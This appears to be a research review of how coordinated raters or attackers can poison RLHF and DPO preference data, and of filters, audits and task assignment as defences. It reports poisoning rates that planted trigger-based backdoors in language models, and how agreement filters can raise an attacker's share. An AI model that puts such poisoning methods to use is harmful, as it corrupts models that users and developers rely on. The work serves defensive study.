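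Poisoning the example answers alone had no lasting effect, because clean DPO training afterwards suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning 1.5% of the preferences alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% of the example refusals and 1% of the preferences gave 100%. The researchers describe this as the same total budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. For the 4,500 example refusals, 0.5% is only about 22. If the researchers used all of Anthropic's roughly 42,500 comparisons, the combined attack needed fewer than 450 false items, and the attack on preferences alone needed about 640.

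The pattern was stronger when Sanderson and colleagues used RLHF with a separate reward model. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but it revived a backdoor the attacker had planted in the example answers. This may help explain the earlier 5% figure. Rando and Tramèr had also included their poisoned conversations in both stages, although they say their attack still works when the first stage is clean.

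These results are for a single attacker who uses the same trigger throughout. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who didn't know about each other and used different triggers. In the DPO version, each trigger had its own effect, and when a prompt contained both, the model behaved as if only the later attacker's trigger were present. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that agreeing on a plan matters, but it concerns agreement across stages of training, not among raters who judge the same answers.

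### Warning signs in the scores

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the rater's preferred answer the higher score. Wenbin Wu compared accuracy with the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, even though it changed which answer the model preferred in 11% of pairs. The margin fell steadily as Wu reversed more labels, halving at about 16% for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

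The reward models' own scores did not reveal the damage. For each of 200 prompts, Wenbin Wu generated 64 answers and used reward models to pick the best one. A reward model trained on the original labels rated the picks of the model trained with half the labels reversed no higher than random choices. But the latter model's own scores rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen them steadily improve.

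Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption by comparing several models trained on the corrupted data with several trained on the original data. But a developer who suspects poisoning usually has no clean version of the data to use for comparison.

Checking for a shrinking margin might also miss a coordinated group. Wenbin Wu reversed labels either at random or according to how close the two answers were. Random reversals shrink the margin because they contradict the labels on similar pairs, but labels that all follow one false rule may widen it. Rando and Tramèr found that their reward models grew *more* confident in the wrong answer as the share of poison rose. On a topic that a group had captured, a wide margin could mean only that the group's labels agreed with each other.

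### Filters that nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have tested coordinated raters directly against an agreement or transitivity filter. Such a test would have honest and coordinated raters judge the same answers, apply the filter, and count how many labels it removed from each side. The filters that researchers have tried against planned poison look for other signs:

| What the filter treats as suspicious | Who tested it | What happened |
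|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average of a class | Koh and colleagues | Attacks succeeded on emails and film reviews but did little on handwritten digits |
| Distance from the nearest neighbors | Koh and colleagues | One attack would have done as much damage without this filter |
| Unusual features | Koh and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Little or no effect in most tests |
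| High penalties | Koh and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Cut errors on the Enron emails by a few points, and largely failed on preferences about harmful answers |
| Low penalties | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Caught about 60% of one kind of poison and missed two others |
| Disagreement with other raters | Apparently nobody | Unknown |
| Cycles in a rater's judgments | Apparently nobody | Unknown |

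One practical reason for the gap is that only one person judged each pair in Anthropic's dataset, which several of these studies used, so neither kind of filter would have anything to check. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting many judgments on each pair and taking the majority. They point out that only 70 people labeled one large safety dataset, so four malicious raters could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. But they didn't test whether a majority vote would have stopped their attack.

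A group that fills a whole panel will pass an agreement filter, and no experiment is needed to show this. It's much less clear how often real raters could fill a panel, how well they would keep to a shared script over thousands of tasks, and whether honest comparisons on related topics would correct the reward model anyway.

There is even less evidence about what happens to honest labels. These studies mostly report how much poison remained or how the trained model behaved, not which honest labels the filter discarded. Pathmanathan and colleagues' penalty filter removed twice as many comparisons as the attacker had poisoned, so at least half of those it removed were unpoisoned. The share was probably much higher, because the filter missed most of the poison. Nobody checked whether the discarded labels included the ones that contradicted the attacker.

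## What happens to honest raters who disagree with the rest?

Annotation researchers have found that common filters often remove honest raters when no attacker is present. In a poisoning attack, removing honest labels gives the coordinated group a larger share of the labels that remain.

### Experts, minorities and careless raters

Suppose most raters believe that antibiotics cure colds. A pharmacist will disagree with them, and a rater who clicks at random will sometimes disagree too. When raters choose the better of two condolence messages, those from a community with its own mourning customs may disagree with the majority even though nobody has made a mistake. A developer would want to trust the pharmacist, ignore the random clicks, and decide deliberately how to treat the community's view.

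Many filters reduce a rater's record to one number, such as how often the rater disagrees with the majority. Suppose the pharmacist disagrees with the majority on 20% of the questions, those that involve a common misconception. A rater from the minority community disagrees on a different 20%, those that touch on its customs. A careless rater reads 60% of the questions and flips a coin on the rest, disagreeing with the majority on half of those. All three disagree with the majority 20% of the time, so no cutoff on that number can remove the careless rater and keep the other two.

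A rater can also be both an expert and a member of a minority. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that raters who belong to a minority may be the only ones who recognize coded language aimed at it.

Outnumbered experts do better when the other raters' errors are independent. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers a few perfect experts among n raters, where everyone else guesses between two labels. Majority voting is reliable if the number of experts is well above the square root of n. With 100 raters, the majority is right about 85% of the time with 10 experts and nearly 99% of the time with 20. But if the other raters share a misconception, even 49 experts will lose every vote. Most of the more elaborate ways of combining answers also strengthen the majority's answer, according to *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019).

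A developer can learn more from which topics the disagreements are about. The careless rater's disagreements are scattered across every topic, while the pharmacist's are all about medicine. But a coordinated group that answers honestly except on its chosen topic will look just like the pharmacist, so a rule that keeps raters who disagree on only one topic will keep the group too.

Raters' reasons can help distinguish honest disagreement from carelessness. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choices. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Where the split was between hate speech and offensive, 58% of the pairs who chose different labels had at least half of their highlighted words in common. Raters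 who chose the same label overlapped about as much, so the dissenters seem to have read as carefully as the others but drawn the line in a different place. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three raters per post, any two-to-one split could still be one person's mistake.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to decide whether one sentence follows from another, explain each label, and then judge which explanations were valid. Automatic error detectors were significantly worse than people at telling mistakes from reasonable differences. GPT-4, the best system tested, also fell short of people, though newer models may do better. The procedure took 7,732 validity judgments for 500 items, so it would be expensive to use on a large preference dataset.

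Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) take another approach in *NUTMEG*, using raters' backgrounds to infer a separate correct label for each group. They simulated 150 raters, 80% from one group and 20% from another, with five raters per item. As the two groups disagreed on more items, older methods recovered the minority's true labels less often, while NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. It did less well for the minority, partly because some items had too few minority raters to separate dissent from carelessness.

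Ivey and colleagues simulated raters who sometimes answer at random, but not raters who collude. If colluding raters all claimed the same background, NUTMEG might preserve their dishonest ratings as a legitimate minority opinion.

### What removing inconsistent raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The appendix gives 55% for a wider pool of PRISM pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to much the same request in different words.

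The filtering result comes from PluriHarms alone and uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into 36 types of harm and calculated, for each rater and each type with at least five rated prompts,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the type / variance expected from random groups of prompts the same rater scored

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for prompts on one topic, such as privacy, vary as much as their scores for a random mixture of prompts. Most raters' average ratios were below 1. The researchers then split the raters at the median.

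The 13-point difference mentioned earlier is the gap between these two halves, and the more consistent raters judged content more harmful. The paper also describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but the average for all raters lies about midway between the halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. The 18.6% figure for reversed verdicts comes from this test. The appendix lists 17 prompts that flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted and 11 that flipped when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% may combine the two counts, since their total of 28 would be about that share of 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11%.

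The filter may have removed only noise. Someone who answers at random on a 100-point scale will average about 50, which lowers the average score of any prompt that attentive people rate at 80. On seriously harmful prompts, random answers would therefore look like leniency even if the raters had no lenient views. Scores of 100 and 0 for the same reactor request fit this explanation.

But the filter may also have changed whose judgment counts. Raters who gave higher harm ratings on average tended to be less inconsistent (the correlation was −0.65), so the filter gave strict raters more weight. Careful raters can also seem inconsistent by this ratio, because prompts of the same type aren't equally harmful. In PluriHarms, a question about how a school records grades had an average score of 28, while one about the personal details it keeps on pupils had 51. A rater who distinguishes between the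 two will have a higher variance than one who rates both as very harmful.

Both explanations could be partly right, and we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributes. Age, politics, education and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the raters the filter excluded apparently didn't come mostly from one demographic group.

Whether the shift is acceptable depends on the raters' role, as it does for agreement checks. Coyne adds that raters who represent the public may have some authority over how a model behaves, and a filter that favors strict raters would undermine the reason for consulting them.

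### How many honest labels do filters discard?

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct measurement in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people judged 350 items for safety, and the dataset's creators had flagged 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 survey questions about their work, and 40 had been flagged.

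Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways of scoring raters: average agreement with other raters; CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items; and MACE, which estimates how likely each rater is to give the true answer. All three often removed honest people who disagreed instead of spammers. They identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, and on the survey data they never did better than keeping everyone. When they removed more than about 5%, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine raters. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups, so a developer who removed as many raters as there were spammers would have gone well past 5%.

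The filters failed because most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the filters are designed to detect erratic behavior. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, the two agreement-based methods couldn't find them. MACE found them all in the safety data but not in the survey. Honest opinions were spread out, so a fixed answer near the middle agreed with more people than many sincere answers did. A coordinated group could benefit in the same way, although these data were ratings and survey answers, and nobody had coordinated the false answers.

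For preference data, we have only partial measurements. Zhang and colleagues, who studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, note that NVIDIA left pairs with high disagreement out of the public version of HelpSteer2. That version has about 10,000 of the roughly 12,000 pairs, so about one in six is missing. Removing a pair discards the majority's labels as well as the dissenters', which is fairer to dissenters than keeping only the majority's, but it also discards any expert corrections on that pair.

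Some of the missing labels may well have corrected other raters' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements by hand and found that an error in one of the answers played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Such errors can be hard to spot, so one rater may have noticed an error that the others missed. A literature review, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), warns that a project can reach high agreement scores by removing the people or labels that diverge. A high score after filtering is therefore poor evidence that the filter kept the right labels.

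Minority raters may lose more than others when the filter relies on a reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that removes cultural minorities' comparisons if a general reward model agrees with them, to train on what is distinctive. Between a third and a half of the data remained. A consistency filter would instead have kept the comparisons the model agreed with and discarded that third to a half. In four of the five public datasets that Djuhera and colleagues checked, a reward model conflicted with only 20–30% of labels. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

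A majority vote can also discard correct answers. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) compared crowdworkers with experts on several tasks. In identifying events in news text, 98.5% of the labels the majority chose were correct, but the majority found only 37.5% of the correct labels, while experts found 94.4%. The gap was much smaller for medical relations, where the majority found 78% and experts found 89%.

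In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, picking one winner discarded another answer that a majority had also accepted. For example, both 1957 and 1963 can be reasonable dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The result shows that a losing answer is often acceptable, but it is weak evidence of how often a minority's view is lost.

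### Minority labels that reach training

A model can learn to go against minority labels even if no filter removes them. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two small models on synthetic conversations about global issues, in which people held conflicting opinions. For majority opinions, the margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers rose during training. For the least common opinions, it was negative and kept falling, so the models increasingly favored answers that people with those opinions had rejected.

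Even without a filter, a Bradley-Terry model favors the answer most raters prefer, but dissenters limit that answer's lead. Filtering them out can therefore make a contested question look settled. If 80 people prefer answer A and 20 prefer answer C, the best-fitting margin is ln(80/20), or 1.39 in A's favor. If a filter removes half of the dissenters, the margin rises to ln(80/10), or 2.08. If it removes them all, no finite margin fits best, and training will keep pushing the scores apart until something else stops it.

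Later training may widen the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses "preference collapse", in which optimizing a language model against a learned reward amplifies biases in the preference data. Yao and colleagues tested models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how strong the effect is in today's much larger models.

### How filtering can raise an attacker's share

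Suppose a coordinated group supplies a share e of the labels in a slice. A filter keeps a fraction a of the group's labels and a fraction h of the honest ones. The group's new share is

new share = ea / (ea + (1 − e)h)

| Group's share before | Group's labels kept (a) | Honest labels kept (h) | Group's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 40% | 100% | 80% | 45% |
| 40% | 30% | 90% | 18% |
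| 5% | 100% | 50% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 80% | 6.2% |

If a group supplies a fraction e of the labels in a slice, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the group's labels and h of the honest ones, the filter multiplies the group's odds, e/(1 − e), by a/h. This helps the group whenever a is larger than h. If the filter keeps all of the group's labels and half of the honest ones, any group with more than a third of the slice ends up with a majority. If it keeps 80% of the honest labels instead, the group needs more than about 44%. Filters used one after another multiply the odds each time, so three that each keep all of the group's labels and 80% of the honest ones have about the same effect as one that keeps half of the honest ones.

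No published experiment has measured a and h for a coordinated group, but under a strict cycle filter they could be 1 and 0.5. An honest rater who compares all three answers about antibiotics produces a cycle about 13% of the time. Suppose every rater judges five such sets of answers, and the developer drops anyone with even one cycle. The filter would remove about half of the honest raters but nobody in the coordinated group, because the group's false ranking contains no cycles.

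The filter improves the honest labels. Honest raters who pass it prefer A to C 94% of the time, compared with 88% for all honest raters. But if the coordinated group makes up 40% of the raters, filtering raises the share of labels that favor C from 47% to 60%, which changes the majority's answer about antibiotics from right to wrong. A real filter would probably tolerate a few cycles, which would make the effect smaller.

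A developer has to measure h within the slice, because a filter that keeps 95% of honest labels overall might keep very few on one topic. If the slice's only honest label is the expert's correction from the earlier example, a filter that removes it leaves only the group's labels in the slice.

### When filtering is still worthwhile

Developers still have a good reason to filter, because most of the labels they discard may be ordinary mistakes that do harm if left in. *CleanRM* (2026) describes noise as pervasive in preference data and explains that it can bias a reward model and carry over into the language model's training. People who checked a sample of the labels that Skywork AI's filter reversed agreed with 92% of the changes. If a coordinated group supplies 5% of the labels in a slice, a filter that mistakenly discards a fifth of the honest labels raises the group's share by only about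 one percentage point. That increase is worth accepting if the filter also removes many errors.

This defense holds when most raters are right about the question. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which raters shared a bias. Group verdicts were biased too, but they mostly had fewer misses and false alarms than individual verdicts. A shared bias therefore makes filtering harmful only if it is strong enough to make most raters wrong.

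Measures of average quality can hide the topics where a mistaken majority outvotes the raters who are right. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on 98% of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 2%, where many share a misconception. Replacing single labels with the majority of three raises overall accuracy from 79% to 89% but lowers accuracy on the small set from 40% to 35%. A developer who checked a random sample would see a large improvement and could easily miss the decline.

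Honest raters might also lean the same way for reasons unrelated to what they know. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that agreement checks wouldn't remove the error. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data for it yet.

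## Can a small set of trusted judgments show which group is honest?

Ratings alone can't show which of two equally consistent groups is right, but a few of the developer's own judgments can. Steinhardt and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof. The number of trusted judgments it needs doesn't grow with the dataset. The method suits questions with a right answer, but it can miss a group that lies about only one topic.

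### Recovering the groups and checking them

The raters in the setting that Steinhardt and colleagues studied score single items from 0 to 1, and the goal is to find the best items. Their method could cover preference data if each pair of answers counts as one item, which scores 1 when the first answer is better and 0 when the second is. It has four steps:

1. The developer assigns items to raters at random, about k to each.
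2. Once the raters have finished, the manager judges about k₀ random items. No rater can tailor their answers to the manager's, because the ratings are already in.
3. An algorithm estimates which items each rater would have put at the top if they had rated everything. It looks for lists that match the recorded ratings while limiting how many distinct patterns the lists contain. Reliable raters broadly agree, so their lists should come out nearly identical.
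4. The developer scores each rater's list against the manager's judgments, keeps the αn raters whose lists fit best, and selects the items they favor.

Here n is the number of raters, and α is the share that the developer assumes is reliable. At most 1/α separate groups of αn raters can exist, so the manager is in effect choosing among a few rankings, which is far easier than ranking every item. The algorithm works for the same reason, although it scores raters one by one and never has to decide who belongs to a group.

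Suppose n raters judge n items. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones if

k ≥ C₁ / (βα³ε⁴)

k₀ ≥ C₂ log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

β is the share of items to select, such as the best half, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Neither formula contains n. The manager's workload stays the same for the reason that a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. The manager is estimating how well a few rankings agree with their own judgments, and the precision of that estimate depends on how many items they check. Each rater's workload does grow if items outnumber raters, since somebody has to rate every item.

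The method requires far more work from each rater than from the manager. If 40% of raters are reliable, the developer wants the best half of the items, ε is 0.1 and both constants are 1, the manager judges about 780 items and each rater more than 300,000. Halving ε multiplies the raters' work by 16. The manager's figure is already close to the minimum, but Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' figure is probably too high. They hope the true requirement is closer to log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which would be about 230 here.

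The proof requires reliable raters to broadly agree with the manager as well as err independently. When the manager considers one item much better than another, reliable raters must on average rate it higher too. A rater who matches the manager's yes-or-no verdicts only 60% of the time still qualifies, but the error bound is then three times as large as it is for raters who always match.

### Learning from a few verified examples

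Charikar and colleagues extended the idea to other learning problems and called it semi-verified learning. The learner has a large dataset, of which only a fraction α is genuine, and a small set of verified examples. A list-decodable algorithm can first reduce the large dataset to m candidate answers, and about log(m) verified examples should then be enough to choose among them. Going from 4 candidates to 16 would only double the number of verified examples needed.

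The honest share can be tiny if raters vastly outnumber items. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider raters who each answer r random yes-or-no questions, where honest raters err with probability p. A fixed number of verified answers is enough to recover almost all the others if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each rater answers ten yes-or-no questions and honest raters make no errors, one honest rater in 1,000 is enough to narrow the possible answers to a few candidates. Ten questions have 1,024 possible answer sheets. If honest raters make up more than 1/1,024 of the total, the true sheet must be more common than that, so at least one false sheet must be less common, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every set of ten questions leaves few ways to answer all the questions at once. If honest raters err 27% of the time, the limit rises to about one honest rater in 44. The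 method also needs enough raters for every set of ten questions, which for 1,000 questions means something like 10³⁰ people.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses the trusted judge to remove bad raters, and its method also works with comparisons. Suppose 40% of raters are honest and each errs at most 2.5% of the time. A false answer can attract the other 60% plus the 1% who are honest but mistaken, so any answer that more than 61% of a large pool supports must be true. When agreement is lower, the developer asks the trusted judge and removes everyone who was wrong, so colluders risk losing members when they lie. The number of trusted answers needed does not grow with the dataset. But the proof requires a judge who is never wrong and, with 40% honest raters, an honest error rate of at most 2.5%. Honest raters in the antibiotics example err 12% to 27% of the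 time.

Even the best candidate on a short list may be some way from the truth. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) prove in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that a longer list can include a candidate as close as the developer wants, and that the number of trusted examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Their result covers averages of normally distributed data, so it doesn't yet give developers a method for preferences.

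### Where to spend the audits

An audit here is a trusted judge's check of one pair of answers. Suppose the developer has narrowed the data to two groups whose rankings differ on 1% of pairs. The chance that N random audits miss every difference is 0.99^N, which doesn't fall below 5% until N reaches 299. Even then, the developer may have found only one contested pair, and the judge could be wrong about it. Finding nine such pairs would take about 900 random audits on average.

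The developer can compute which pairs two rankings order differently without any human judgment, and then audit only those pairs. If one group is right on all of them, and the judge is right 80% of the time with independent errors, the majority result of nine audits will favor that group 98% of the time.

| Contested pairs audited | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
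| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% |

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) describe a setting where a single trusted check is enough. A learner wants to know which of two models is more accurate and has two advisers, only one of whom is honest. The advisers report the true answers and the models' answers to many sample questions. Where their reports conflict, the learner checks one disputed value, finds out who lied, and relies on the other adviser for everything else. This works because the check is infallible and one adviser is honest throughout. Canetti and colleagues also prove that a learner who sees the truth only in random labeled samples needs at least 1/η of them to guarantee an error of at most η, even with the advisers' help. For an error of 1%, that is at least 100 samples.

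Choosing which data to check doesn't always reduce the number of checks needed. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (Black and Ye, 2025) studies a learner who can ask whether a given data point came from the genuine source. Choosing well saves many checks in testing whether many categories are equally common, but none in estimating a simple rate. If a share λ of the data is genuine, estimating a rate to within an error of ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²λ) checks, or about 1,000 with 40% genuine data and an error of five percentage points. So a developer can probably find out with few checks which of two rankings is right, but would need many more to estimate how evenly honest people divide between two answers.

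Auditing only contested pairs can also miss topics where one group supplies every label, as the attackers did with secret trigger phrases, because nobody contests the group's answers. The developer should also audit some uncontested pairs, spread across topics. A random sample would need 2,995 audits for a 95% chance of including at least one pair from a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data.

### Groups that lie about one topic

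A group can pass an audit of its overall record and still be lying about one topic, such as antibiotics, because the theorem of Steinhardt and colleagues limits only the average error. If a developer selects 50,000 of 100,000 items with an allowed error of 5%, as many as 2,500 of them could be wrong, more than enough to cover a topic with 900 items. Reducing the allowed error to 1% would require at least 20,000 judgments from the manager, again with the constant set to 1. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the learner would have to verify a large share of all the items to find a few that could be false.

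Auditing contested pairs helps less than the 98% figure suggests if the developer lumps all topics together. Suppose two groups disagree on 1,000 pairs, 100 about antibiotics and the rest ordinary disagreements. Nine pairs drawn at random for auditing would include none about antibiotics 39% of the time. When they did include one, the results on other topics would usually outweigh it, and a group that had answered those carefully would be judged honest.

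It is safer to audit nine pairs on each contested topic and apply the verdict only to that topic. For 200 topics, this takes 1,800 audits. If verdicts are 98% accurate, the developer should expect about four wrong ones, so topics where a mistake could hurt someone should get more than nine audits.

### Audit questions that leak

Many developers hide gold questions, whose answers they know, among a rater's ordinary tasks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers can spot and flag gold questions when the pool is small and questions recur. It also reports a rule of thumb that a worker should get about as many gold questions as the square root of the number of labels they supply, or 50 for 2,500 labels. If 12 accounts each answered 50 questions from a pool of 200, together they would see about 97% of the pool. A group that recognized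 the gold questions could answer them honestly and lie on the other tasks.

In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) found a different kind of leak at Microsoft, where crowdworkers compared the quality of two videos. They retested 26 workers with suspicious records. Fifteen passed the usual gold questions but failed once properties of the video files no longer revealed the expected answers.

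The leak badly distorted the results. On a scale from −3 to 3, workers who had passed the original gold questions rated lightly compressed videos 1.9 points worse than the originals, although in theory the difference should not have been visible. The gap was 0.1 points with redesigned questions and 1.6 with no gold questions, so the leaked questions were no better than having none. Many of the workers who passed the leaked questions seem to have relied on the same cue, which would make their false ratings agree even if they never spoke to one another. Naderi and Cutler also included a second set of gold questions that they did not use for filtering, and participants who passed the redesigned set got these right 97.5% of the time.

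Audits done after the raters finish can't leak this way, because nobody chooses the pairs until then. The pairs can leak later if the developer reuses them as gold questions.

### When the judge shares the mistake

The 98% figure depends on the judge's errors being independent. If the judge instead has an 80% chance of understanding a topic and otherwise gets every pair on it wrong, the audits will identify the right group 80% of the time, whether there are nine or 900. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues has the same weakness, because it defines reliable raters as those who broadly agree with the manager. A manager who believes that antibiotics cure colds will select raters who believe it too.

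Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% that independent errors would have given. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but Kohli got a similar result of 2.0 votes on a task that involved choosing the better of two answers. For human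 annotators, the figure was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

A pharmacist and a published clinical guideline would be a better check on the antibiotics question than nine people from the company that supplied the raters.

### Whose judgment counts

On questions of taste or values, a trusted judge can't show who is honest. *A Data Prism* illustrates this with an example from market research. A company has reviews from a mixed crowd and wants to know what full-time students think, so it hires some students to review a few products. The algorithm uses their reviews to recover students' preferences from the whole dataset and treats everyone else as potentially adversarial. If the judge of condolence messages comes from the majority community, the same algorithm will set aside the raters from the minority community, even though nobody has lied.

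Whether that is acceptable again depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, so the designers can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have some authority of their own. Gold answers written by the designers fit the first role, and an expert can check evidence about facts. Neither method fairly tests raters who represent a population. For those raters, the developer should instead check that the accounts belong to separate people from that population.

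Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators' role for each. A pharmacist could check an answer about colds for accuracy, while a representative panel judges its tone. The judge should also be able to accept both answers. Chua and colleagues warn that even methods designed to respect diverse views can lose acceptable alternatives if they end by selecting a single answer.

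### Reviewing contested labels before deleting them

A developer who deletes conflicting labels before auditing can no longer tell which pairs to audit, because the remaining labels look unanimous. Keeping the original labels requires only extra storage, and the developer can leave a contested topic out of training until the audits are done.

Trusted judgments can also help decide which labels to review. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how a reward model's penalty on a trusted set would change if a given training label counted slightly more, and treated labels that would increase the penalty as suspicious. In one test, they reversed 6.6% of 15,000 labels to favor longer answers, so the false labels followed a rule, as a coordinated group's would. The method ranked a false label as more suspicious than an ordinary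 one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for detectors that looked for unusual or uncertain examples.

As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, provided they were suited to exposing the bias. Min and colleagues chose comparisons in which the better answer was also concise, which required knowing what kind of bias to look for. When the trusted set came from a different dataset, the figure dropped to 62%. Trusted comparisons about cooking would probably reveal little about a lie concerning antibiotics.

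The researchers then applied the method to the original labels and had people review the 100 most suspicious. The reviewers judged 47 to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with only 13 wrong in a random 100. Reviewing the suspicious labels therefore found more than three times as many errors, but deleting them automatically would have removed 38 correct labels.

When two answers are one point apart, three honest raters will disagree on 59% of pairs. That is too many to review, so the developer should look for topics where whole groups of raters differ consistently. Reward models can also help find divided opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and these were better than standard models at distinguishing pairs that divide raters from pairs on which they agree.

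Attackers could also abuse the review process by disputing honest labels to keep them out of training. A group with 5% of the raters would have a member on 14% of randomly assigned panels of three, and could start a dispute on any of them. Auditing a sample from each topic limits the damage, because nine audits can resolve the disputes in a topic whether the group has disputed 50 pairs or 5,000.

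## Can task assignment, rater weighting or robust training limit a coordinated group?

A coordinated group does the most damage when its members can all judge the same topic. Assigning tasks at random prevents this, and few other defences achieve as much for so little money. If a group makes up 1% of the raters and can't choose its tasks, it will supply about 1% of the labels on every topic, including antibiotics. To make answer C beat answer A, it would need about 43% of the whole rater pool instead of 43% of the labels on one small topic.

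Limits on each account matter most when raters choose their own tasks. Suppose honest raters have compared A and C 400 times, and the group needs about 305 false comparisons to reverse the majority. A single account could supply them all, but a limit of ten comparisons per account on any one topic would force the group to use 31 accounts. Identity checks make each account more expensive, though perhaps not by much. The dealer who told AlgorithmWatch that he obtained ten false accounts a day could supply 31 in four days, and a bribed rater can pass the checks with a real identity.

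Random assignment also ignores expertise, so questions about antibiotics go to people who know no medicine. Reserving those questions for qualified raters brings back the small pools that a dozen accounts can dominate. When attackers write their own prompts, as in the experiments of Rando and Tramèr and of Hillel and colleagues, the developer has no prompts to assign.

### Steering a model with honest judgments

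Whoever assigns raters to questions can bias a model without any false labels. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, call this person the collector. Suppose Alice is stricter than Bob about health answers, and Bob is stricter than Alice about politics. To get a cautious model, the collector gives Alice the health question and Bob the political one. To get a permissive model, the collector swaps them. Either way, each rater judges one answer truthfully. Reassigning a rater who is equally strict about everything doesn't help the collector, because that strictness enters the data the same number of times whichever questions the rater gets.

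The researchers tested this by replaying recorded judgments from DICES, a dataset in which 104 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. To imitate a project with limited time, they used each person's judgments on only three of 104 training items, with three people per item and a fixed gender mix on each panel. The collector used each person's judgments on 100 other items to predict how they would judge the training items, then searched for the assignment with the most predicted "unsafe" verdicts. The researchers then used the assigned people's real judgments to train a small language model to flag unsafe replies. For comparison, they also trained models on random assignments that met the same limits.

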